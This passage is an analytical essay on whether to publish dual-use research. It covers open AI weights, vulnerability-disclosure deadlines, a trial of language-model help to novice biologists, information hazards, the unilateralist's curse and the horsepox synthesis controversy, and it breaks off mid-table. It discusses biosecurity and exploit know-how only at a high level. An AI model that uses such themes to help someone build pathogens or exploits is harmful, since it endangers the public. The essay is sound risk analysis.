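The racing argument still holds, because the organisations with enough chips are the ones competing for the lead. They can also make the most use of each other's research. High costs keep the number of rivals small, which should make it easier to agree to wait. Unequal hardware can also restore part of the lead. If the rival in the example needs 4 extra months because it has fewer chips, the lead grows to 7 months, which is just enough time for the safety measure.

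OpenAI's premise has held up less well. Publishing papers doesn't give everyone an AI when hardly anyone can afford to train one, and leading developers publish less than they used to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI*, claims that they have stopped publishing their advances altogether. The wealthiest developers now have both the most hardware and some secret algorithms.

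Hibbard's barrier has a large gap because it applies only to training. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, and people who download released weights don't have to train the model themselves. Open weights therefore come much closer than open research to putting AI in everybody's hands, as Musk and Altman said they wanted, but they also raise Levy's question about Dr. Evil again.

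Alexander, who once dismissed that question, has returned to it on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists hacking, harassment and advice for terrorists among the possible harms, and describes AIs as having recently become very good at hacking. Supporters of open weights reply that criminals will get such models anyway and that good people can use them for defence. Malo Bourgon, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony published by openparliament.ca that people want models that can help discover new drugs, but that the same models might help someone create an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon. He asked whether those models should be open source.

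## When does publishing help defenders more than attackers?

Bourgon's question applies to any dual-use result, and the answer may vary. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offered a way to work it out case by case. They wrote at Oxford while AI researchers were arguing about whether to release programs that produce convincing text. Both sides had borrowed ideas from computer security, where people who find a software flaw usually publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that what works for software flaws would also work for viruses or AI.

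The framework covers only deliberate misuse. A result that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its other benefits, such as curing disease.

### What attackers gain

Attackers gain nothing from a publication if they would have had the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. A criminal gang with good programmers can find software flaws on its own, but few gangs could make an original discovery in virology.

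Researchers often argue that a rival laboratory will publish the same thing soon, so their own paper makes no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe don't count this as a reason to publish. If everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes, and the result resembles the unilateralist's curse, where the most optimistic party decides for all. They would prefer each researcher to ask what the whole field should do. That rule suits a field that can agree on norms, but it is less useful to a researcher whose rivals have already refused to hold back, as Joliot did when Szilard asked him to, because withholding a paper then only delays publication of the findings.

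A published result helps attackers only if they notice it, understand it and have whatever else they need to apply it. Someone with ready-made attack code may need little more than a computer, whereas someone with a paper on enriching uranium still needs an industrial plant. Even defensive research can help attackers, since a person who knows how a detector works can learn to evade it.

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to find it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". In AI, the range depends on what a developer releases. An original idea helps strong teams that hadn't thought of it, code helps weaker programmers who couldn't have rebuilt the system from a paper, and weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

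### What defenders gain

Publication can warn defenders of a danger or give them ideas for a remedy. It does neither if they already knew. After that, somebody has to look for a remedy, a good one has to be possible, and it has to reach the people at risk. Fields differ most in these last two respects:

| What someone publishes | Is there a good remedy? | How does the remedy spread? |
|---|---|---|
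| A flaw in a website | Usually a small change to the code | The owner changes the site once |
| A flaw in downloaded software | Usually a patch | Often by automatic update |
| A weakness in master-key locks | Only giving up master keys | One building at a time |
| A way to make a virus that resists vaccines | Perhaps none | There may be nothing to spread |
| A design for enriching uranium | None that protects a city | There is nothing to spread |
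| An AI system that imitates voices | Checking callers' identity in other ways | Huge numbers of people change a habit |

In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. He conceded that there was no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of replacing the lock system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he had followed the custom in computer security, where publishing a flaw normally gets it fixed.

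### A simple condition

Let *c* be the share of would-be attackers who are able to act, and *s* the chance that an attacker who can act succeeds. If the number of would-be attackers and the damage per successful attack stay the same, total harm is proportional to *c* × *s*. Publication tends to raise *c*, but it lowers *s* if defenders respond. Publication reduces harm when *c* × *s* falls.

For a software flaw with a patch, the product might change from

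0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

For a biological finding without a remedy, it might change from

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to 0.03 × 0.45 = 0.0135.

Publication triples the share of capable attackers in both cases. The software defenders cut the attackers' chance of success to a fifth of what it was, so harm falls by 40%. The biologists can cut it by only a tenth, so harm rises to 2.7 times what it was. The share of capable attackers multiplied by their chance of success is still smaller in biology than in software, but one successful attack with a pathogen could do far more damage than one break-in to a computer.

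Timing matters too. If the flaw becomes public before anyone has patched it, the product jumps to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Suppose it stays there for *d* days, until everyone installs the patch, and is 0.06 for the rest of the year. The average over the year is then

0.06 + 0.24 × *d*/365,

which is below the original 0.10 only if *d* is less than about 61 days. But if half of the would-be attackers already knew about the flaw, keeping quiet would have meant 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 all year, and publishing would be better even if patching took nine months. So the case for publishing a software flaw depends on how quickly people patch it and how many attackers have already found it.

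### Giving the vendor a head start

Computer security researchers try to shorten the dangerous period through coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the software) and publish it after a fixed time, which gives the vendor a chance to write a patch and a reason to hurry.

Some researchers prefer full disclosure, telling everyone about a flaw at once. Ransbotham and Mitra (2016), in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, found that full disclosure leads to attacks but that the attacks end sooner. Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what the vendor fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* estimated that attackers target patched flaws more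 often, on average, than flaws that are still secret or that are public but unpatched.

AI has made that comparison much faster. In May 2026 a security team used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to study a patch for Drupal, software for running websites. The team had a working attack 51 minutes after the patch came out, according to SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*. A human had to step in once, when the AI got stuck. The columnist, who worked on the test, estimated that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

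Since 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in Google's and other companies' software, had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the patch before publishing the details. In November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team was ending the extra 30 days because attackers can work out the details from a patch almost at once. The 90-day deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich also argued that secrecy now protects users less because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

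Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the disclosure deadline immediately could expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. They also worried that engineers would fix flaws with deadlines before more serious flaws without them, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages partly because of these objections.

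Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a cut in its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it was seeing separate parties find the same flaw more often. It will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, a delay that Silvanovich thinks creates a false sense of secrecy. She is probably right about skilled attackers. The delay may still hinder less skilled ones, who can follow a published explanation but couldn't work out the flaw from the patch.

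Neither announcement reports how often people rediscover flaws, and the available data on attacks are mixed. For 2018, Google measured an average of 63 days between a flaw's patch and its exploitation, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reported that by 2025 the average was about minus seven days, meaning that attacks typically began before there was a patch. Such attacks are a reason to disclose, since the attackers already knew about the flaws that secrecy was supposed to hide from them.

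VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) used a broader set of flaws, including many that were years old when attackers first used them. The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of an attack was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Attackers had used 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025 and about 24% in 2024 (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026), so there is no steady trend. VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*) that vendors had sometimes issued a public warning before the flaw entered the official catalogue that VulnCheck uses for its dates, so some of these early attacks weren't independent discoveries.

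All these figures describe only the flaws that attackers used, a small minority. Researchers with AI tools found 1,061 of the catalogued flaws that VulnCheck examined, and VulnCheck confirmed attacks on only 14 of them (1.3%). In the first half of 2026, attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly the same as in earlier years, even though the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. Garrity concluded that people had overhyped the danger from AI. But his data end in June, and evidence of an attack often appears long after the flaw does.

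### How slowly patches spread

In 2025, organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, according to SecurityWeek's account of a report by the telecoms company Verizon. They patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack, down from 38%. In June 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws faster and leave less urgent ones for later. It recommends fixing the worst in as little as three days.

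Patching matters more than the exact length of the disclosure deadline. The median patching time of 43 days is within the 61-day limit in the illustration, but half of the cases take longer than the median, and many organisations never finish. If defenders lower the attackers' chance of success only to 0.2, the product after publication is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is worse than not publishing.

Shorter deadlines could also overload the people who write the patches. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who fears that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Silvanovich says Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic admits that some serious flaws it reported have passed its old 90-day deadline and are still unpublished. It is giving the maintainers of the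 affected software another 30 days.

### Do many eyes find the flaws?

If the many-eyes argument is right, open code should lose its flaws faster than closed code. *Increased security through open source* (2008) cites evidence that open source projects release patches almost twice as fast. This supports the part of the argument about fixing flaws, but a fast patch doesn't show that people found the flaw quickly.

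Other results are less favourable. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) describes a study in which files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security flaw as files changed by fewer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to open source, because large and complicated files attract more developers and would have more flaws anyway. It also counts people who edited the code, whereas the argument relies on people who check it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adding contributors by itself makes code safer.

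*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) compared collections of reusable open source code and found that flaws lasted longest in RubyGems and NPM, where developers released new versions most often. Frequent releases evidently don't guarantee that anyone is looking for old mistakes.

Two cases show how much the security of open code depends on who examines it. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypted a large share of web traffic. The faulty code had been public for two years. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logins on a test system were taking about half a second too long, and discovered a back door in a compression tool that many Linux systems use. A contributor had spent around two years earning enough trust to insert it. The attacker could join the project because it was open, but for the same reason an outsider could trace the delay to its cause before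 most systems had installed the tampered version.

AI may now give open-source software the scrutiny that volunteers didn't. But Project Zero and Anthropic have both found that AI can report flaws faster than people can fix them.

### What written instructions leave out

In biology, tacit knowledge is often the first thing that limits attackers. An experienced biologist can see that cells look unhealthy, keep samples clean without thinking about it, and guess why yesterday's experiment failed. People mostly learn these skills by working beside someone who already has them. Teams have tacit knowledge too, such as knowing which colleague can make an unreliable machine work.

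Past weapons programmes suggest that the need for practical experience is a barrier. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had money, laboratories and members with science degrees. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo, and nobody is known to have caught the disease. Scientists later identified the bacteria as a strain used in animal vaccines. The Soviet Union had far more expertise, yet it sent experienced staff as well as documents when it moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan in the 1980s.

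These cases don't show that the barrier is permanent. Aum Shinrikyo also made the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. A professional may need no help, as the anthrax letters suggest if Bruce Ivins sent them. Barriers also fall when companies turn a difficult skill into a kit or a service, as they have with making DNA. In the illustration, *c* is as low as 0.01 because of tacit knowledge, and each of these changes would raise it.

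### A trial with 153 beginners

AI language models might replace some of the help that beginners used to need from a teacher. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run without their safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants tried five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no teachers and no written protocols from the organisers.

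Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups is very wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

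The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, against 55% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people with models were more likely to get that far. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues devised another analysis. It estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

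Tacit knowledge partly explains why the benefit was modest. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. But over half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be much harder. The models also made errors, such as recommending the wrong materials, which newer models may make less often.

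The internet-only result also matters for publication, because about one beginner in 15 completed the core tasks with information that was already public. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and combine the tasks into one project, none of which the trial required. But an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Models perform strongly on tests of knowledge in developers' own assessments, including ones that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, but Hong and colleagues think such tests may overestimate how much a model can help someone in a laboratory. Neither the test scores nor the trial can establish whether a beginner with a newer model would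 succeed.

### Is the security case for openness weaker in AI?

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI can do things that people normally do, so attackers can use it to exploit people's habits as well as their computers. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people trust a familiar voice, which a software patch can't change.

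Programs that detect AI-generated content are only a partial remedy. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, an AI that writes fake news articles, and a detector to catch them. When the team removed the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the team trained the detector on many of them. A detector for artificial voices would also have to monitor people's calls, and it would sometimes flag real callers.

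Shevlane and Dafoe added that publication may teach defenders little, because large technology companies employ AI researchers who could work out the same ideas. This argument is less convincing for defenders without such researchers, such as a small bank.

Later evidence gives some support to their point about habits. Kutscher reports that email phishing, in which attackers trick people with fraudulent messages, fell to 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, as automatic filters improved. Attackers turned to the telephone, and voice phishing rose to 11%. But Kutscher doesn't say that these callers used artificial voices, and he doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The figures show that people's habits are harder to fix than email systems, but they don't show that AI publications did any damage.

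The software side of the comparison has changed more. In 2020, publishing software flaws seemed to favour defenders because vendors could often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. If attackers can now use a patch to build an exploit within an hour, and organisations take six weeks to install it, defenders have lost part of that advantage. AI and software may therefore be more alike than Shevlane and Dafoe thought, mainly because software has become harder to defend.

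AI research has also become too varied for one answer. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them first, and VulnCheck thinks giving defenders access to stronger models favours them for now. A model that imitates people exploits human habits, which are slow to change. If a model could teach a beginner to make a pathogen, there might be no remedy, and the main protection would be whatever the beginner still couldn't learn from it. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested judging each strand of AI research separately, since a lie detector and a robotic soldier may have quite different effects on attackers and defenders.

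## What are the arguments for holding results back?

If a result would help attackers more than defenders, the obvious response is to withhold it. People who favour this add that researchers shouldn't decide alone whether to publish, because those who publish will tend to be the ones who have underestimated the danger. Opponents answer that secrecy also does harm.

### How true information does harm

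*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists about thirty ways in which true information can harm people, from spoilt film endings to nuclear weapons. Only a few have much to do with publishing research.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out, such as the thought in 1939 that fission might power a bomb. Proof that something works can also help others pursue it, since they then know their effort won't be wasted.

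Publishing can create an attention hazard even when all the information is already public. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to find a good one. Experts who publish a careful list of a country's worst weaknesses do part of that search for him.

These hazards call for different precautions. A journal can reduce a data hazard by printing a paper's idea without its data. But cutting the data doesn't reduce an attention hazard, and a public dispute over the cuts makes it worse. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former spy that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

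Drawing attention to a dangerous technology, even to warn against it, can prompt others to pursue it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that when Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that such weapons must be useful and began to develop them. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Few people would conclude that the treaty was a mistake, so this attention hazard is better treated as one drawback among others than as a reason for silence.

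Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because ignorance can be more dangerous than knowledge. He doesn't recommend secrecy in general.

### Judging a biological result

Lewis and colleagues argue that the danger of a result depends on who might use it, so they object to treating the choice as one between openness and secrecy. A finding that would be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state may be useless to a terrorist without a laboratory.

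Lewis and colleagues want researchers to consider before an experiment whether it is likely to produce something hazardous. If it does, the researchers should work out how much the result would help good and bad actors, then release it in whatever way puts the bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. Lewis and colleagues compare a weapon to a jigsaw puzzle. A new piece is more dangerous when few others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous. When researchers are unsure, they should usually be cautious, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

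In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control wild mice reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated animals. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers wondered whether someone could make a smallpox virus that resisted the vaccine. Lewis and colleagues think the reasons for publishing such a result have to be unusually strong, because the worst outcome would threaten civilisation.

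In 2013 another group announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. They got a journal's permission to withhold its genetic sequence until someone had a treatment. But without the sequence, few other laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Withholding the sequence had delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it seemed. Lewis and colleagues lean towards at least limited disclosure in this case, partly because it would be very difficult to turn the toxin into a weapon that killed huge numbers of people.

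### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five research groups independently make the same discovery, and publishing it would do somewhat more harm than good. The true value of publishing is −1, on a scale where 0 means that the good and the harm are equal. Nobody knows this value, so each group makes an honest estimate, with an independent random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A group publishes if its estimate is above 0.

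For that to happen, its error must be greater than 1. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the probability is

*p* = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16.

So each group gets it right 84% of the time. But the result stays private only if all five do, and the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 0.58.

With twenty groups it would be about 97%. This would happen even though no group is selfish or reckless and the estimates are right on average, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone.

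If the five groups average their estimates before deciding, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. The chance of an error greater than 1, and therefore of publishing, falls to about 1%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) developed this model from the "winner's curse" in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

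Bostrom and colleagues use the hydrogen bomb as one of their historical examples. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, who believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, pieced together how the bomb worked and published the explanation. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

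The curse is weaker if the groups' errors aren't independent, for example because they all learned from the same textbooks and share the same blind spot. If they all make the same error, the chance of publication is 16% whether they decide alone or together. The curse also matters less when a result is clearly terrible. With a true value of −3, the chance that any of the five publishes is below 1%. It matters most when uncertainty is large compared with the harm, and estimates of pandemic risk are very uncertain.

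### When anyone can say no

It might seem safer to require everyone's agreement, but that reverses the problem. Suppose that publishing would do good, with a true value of +1, and that any of the five groups can veto it. A group uses its veto if its estimate is below zero, which again takes an error greater than 1, this time in the pessimistic direction. The probability that at least one group blocks the publication is

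1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 0.58,

so a good paper fails to appear 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused.

A wrong veto is as likely as a wrong publication, but the two are not always equally harmful, because the groups can reverse only the veto. This is a reason to tolerate more wrong vetoes than wrong publications, at least when the possible harm is very large. Continuing to add reviewers who can each stop a paper would go too far, because with twenty of them almost nothing would be published.

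### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could publish or block something on their own should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest several ways to make this correction.

When groups that have made the same discovery disagree about whether to publish it, the simplest remedy is to share their evidence, which may bring them to agree. But they may not know who else has made the discovery, and talking about it may spread the information they are worried about.

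A group can also correct for the curse on its own. Its decision to publish matters only if every other group has decided against it, so it should ask what the result is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before a group publishes, assuming that the true values of discoveries vary around zero about as much as estimates vary around the true values. The threshold is 0.54 with two groups and 1 with four. Five groups would need a slightly higher threshold, but in the example even a threshold of 1 would cut the chance of a wrong publication from 58% to about 11%. At least one group would still publish a result with a true value of +1 about 97% of the time.

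Few people can do this calculation for a real discovery, because nobody knows the distributions. The third suggestion is therefore to defer to others when deciding what to do, while keeping one's own opinion. Researchers could follow the law or a journal's screening rules, hold a majority vote, or imagine how one would go. A majority of the five groups would wrongly choose publication only about 3% of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the chance of wrongly publishing to 16%, though Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt that rule.

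A vote limited to people able to make the discovery would leave out those who thought about the project years ago, decided it was a bad idea and never acquired the skills. It would also leave out the public, who would suffer from a mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to be evidence against their view, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, emphasizes this admission. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that scholars used to be far too deferential, so the curse may have usefully offset this, whereas modern science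 rewards whoever publishes first.

The second answer is the better one. Another is that most famous acts of defiance could do only limited damage if they went wrong, so their good record is little guide to a field where a single failure could outweigh all the successes.

### Horsepox

In January 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta published a paper describing how they had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't infect people and may be extinct in nature. But it is related to the smallpox virus, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century and now officially exists in only two laboratories. Noyce and Evans (2018) defended their experiment in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, but accepted that the same method could be used to make smallpox virus.

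The university's biosafety officers approved the work, lawyers checked the relevant legislation, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at the researchers' request. The publisher, PLOS, sent the paper to its own committee on dual-use research.

The most obvious body to ask was the World Health Organization's committee on smallpox research, and Evans was a member. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) reports that the researchers didn't seek the committee's approval, and that it learned of the work only after they had finished. Noyce and Evans say they had informed the WHO of their research interests. Both accounts may be true, because the researchers could have mentioned their interests without asking for permission.

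Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also thinks reviewers were looking for the wrong danger. Biosafety officers ask whether a virus might infect laboratory staff or escape, and horsepox posed little risk of either. The greater risk came from what readers could learn from the paper.

The main benefit the researchers claimed was a safer smallpox vaccine. Some evidence suggests that the earliest vaccines came from horses, and the researchers hoped that horsepox would cause fewer side effects than the modern vaccine virus. Making the virus from DNA also left them free to use it commercially. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that wanted to develop the vaccine, paid for the work. Noyce and Evans added that similar techniques might help produce viruses that attack cancer.

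Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, replied that the vaccine plan depended on four assumptions, all of which had to be true:

| Assumption | Koblentz's answer |
|---|---|
| The modern vaccine virus descends from horsepox | The strain that the team copied came from a Mongolian horse in 1976 and is almost certainly not the direct ancestor |
| The ancestor would be safer | Its genes give no clear sign of this |
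| Current vaccines aren't safe enough | The newest ones don't cause the heart problems seen with older ones |
| Someone would buy a new one | The US government, the only large enough customer, had said it wasn't interested in funding new types |

DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, were more sympathetic. They pointed out that stockpiled vaccines expire and that governments don't always replace them with the same product. They also thought it unwise to rule out research because nobody could yet prove it would be useful.

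Inglesby objected that, even if the vaccine worked perfectly, the team may not have needed to make the virus, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it would have shared its own horsepox strain. They also could have tested the vaccine without publishing the method. Noyce and Evans can reply that a borrowed strain might not have given the company the same commercial freedom, but that is a weak reason for accepting a risk to everyone else.

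People also disagreed about how much readers could learn from the paper. The PLOS committee said it contained no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus" (quoted in Thiel 2018, *Synthetic viruses*). Thiel, the paper's academic editor, agreed that the individual methods were already known. Drew Endy, who had helped to start the Registry of Standard Biological Parts and now advised the WHO on smallpox research, said, "There are things in this paper that I wouldn't know how to do". DiEuliis and Gronvall thought that only highly experienced people could use it, and that even they would face further difficulties. But a paper that assembles known steps and shows that they work together can save such people a lot of time.

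Critics wrote to the publisher before the paper came out, but it was published anyway. Inglesby noted that a paper can be published as long as one journal accepts it, however many others reject it. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. He concluded that risky work should be reviewed before it is funded or started.

### Esvelt's case for caution about pandemic viruses

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more interested in why no outsiders had discussed the horsepox experiment in advance than in whether the paper was justified. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), he blames competition. Scientists hide their plans so that rivals can't publish first, and therefore get no advice until it is too late to change anything. Outsiders could have suggested working on a virus of similar size without such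 a deadly relative, or testing horsepox as a vaccine without saying where it came from.

Esvelt argues that an engineered pandemic virus could do grave damage to civilisation, since natural ones have killed millions. The skills and tools needed to make viruses are spreading, and the genetic information is already online. A single well-meaning scientist can make a dangerous technique permanently public. Esvelt concludes that experts should confidentially review plans to make mammalian viruses from scratch, because some plans would be hazardous even to share. He also wants tighter checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

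Esvelt worries about publicity as well as the release of data. Specialists already knew that viruses like horsepox could be made, but everyone else learned the implications from the news coverage. When he mentioned dangerous material online, he deliberately left out citations because every link makes it a little easier to find. This secrecy also makes his own claims harder to check.

Esvelt has since taken a stronger position. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, the interviewer recalls a podcast in which Esvelt opposed any experimental work on viruses likely to cause pandemics. Such work carries risks even if nobody publishes it. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* notes that accidents at three laboratories in 2003 and 2004 infected six people with the original SARS virus.

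The interviewer doubted that anyone could understand a new virus without testing it in animals. Fauci, a former head of the US institute for infectious diseases, suggested that researchers could partly avoid this by studying one member of each virus family and hoping that a vaccine designed for it can be adapted to its relatives. If that works, defenders lose less by leaving the most dangerous viruses alone, but a ban on studying those viruses would leave defenders less prepared for a natural outbreak if new viruses often differ from their relatives in some important way.

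### "Others will find it anyway"

Noyce and Evans argued that talented scientists don't need a blueprint. But they also said the work requires advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. If the work is that hard, a blueprint could still help some people.

The objection that attackers would make the discovery anyway holds when the likely attackers are few and skilled enough to have made it already. Lewis and colleagues point out that the objection can fail even for an easy discovery if there are many unskilled attackers, because most of them might never make the discovery on their own. The objection is also weaker when withholding the result would give defenders years rather than weeks.

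### Errors and secret weapons

The botulinum case supports the objection that secrecy keeps mistakes from being corrected. But other scientists corrected this one after they received the bacterium, which didn't have to be given to everyone. The case is therefore a strong argument against letting one group keep a result to itself, but a weaker one for publishing everything.

Secrecy can also hide weapons work, or make innocent work look like weapons work. DiEuliis and Gronvall warn that restrictions on American research can make other countries suspect the United States of breaking the treaty on biological weapons. Bostrom cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who went further and claimed that openness in peacetime would make a country militarily stronger, even if its rivals didn't adopt it. These arguments are most convincing when a government wants to conceal a whole programme, and are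 much weaker when a university group publishes its findings but leaves out part of the method.

### Who would the censors be?

Bostrom concedes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so they tend to see publication as a threat. Scientists can abuse secrecy too. A commentary on the botulinum case, quoted by Lewis and colleagues, called it unethical to impede competitors for personal or commercial reasons.

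Honest censors may not know enough to judge the research. Evans himself said that the authorities may not have fully appreciated the significance of the horsepox work. The people who understand an experiment best are usually those who want to do it, and Bostrom expects scholars to be biased in favour of their own fields. He suggests bringing in outsiders, who are less biased but tend to know less.

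This objection is very strong against officials who can suppress whatever they like without giving reasons, but weaker against a mixed panel that reviews a narrow class of experiments and explains its decisions. People who approve publication can be just as unaccountable. PLOS never published its committee's deliberations on horsepox, although Inglesby wanted it to so that others could learn from them.

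Exceptions to open inquiry may also spread. Bostrom thinks the best argument for an absolute commitment to it may be that norms of truthfulness are fragile, and that people who get used to convenient exceptions will make more of them.

### Keeping defenders in the dark

Some experts thought the mousepox paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox, which encouraged work on drugs. Nobody could have known in advance which researchers would act on the warning, so a private letter to a few officials might not have reached them.

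Sharing results with only the right people is also hard. DiEuliis and Gronvall report that American advisers tried to arrange for bird flu research to be shared only with experts, but the system proved unworkable. When American researchers don't publish a result openly, export rules can require them to get a licence before discussing it with foreign colleagues.

The objection to withholding results is strongest when many people might find a remedy, or when nobody knows who might. Even then, those people often need only part of the paper. The mousepox researchers could have warned that vaccines might fail without explaining how they had altered the virus, but other scientists would then have had to trust them.

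## What did biologists and governments do with dangerous results?

The mousepox and horsepox papers appeared in full because a journal accepted each one and nobody who objected had the power to block them. In four other cases, scientists or officials did weigh the danger before publication, though in one they had only a few days.

| Case | Who decided | Main grounds | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
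| 1918 influenza virus (2005) | Two journals, with a US advisory board's approval | It would help people prepare for pandemics | Full publication, and no known misuse or escape |
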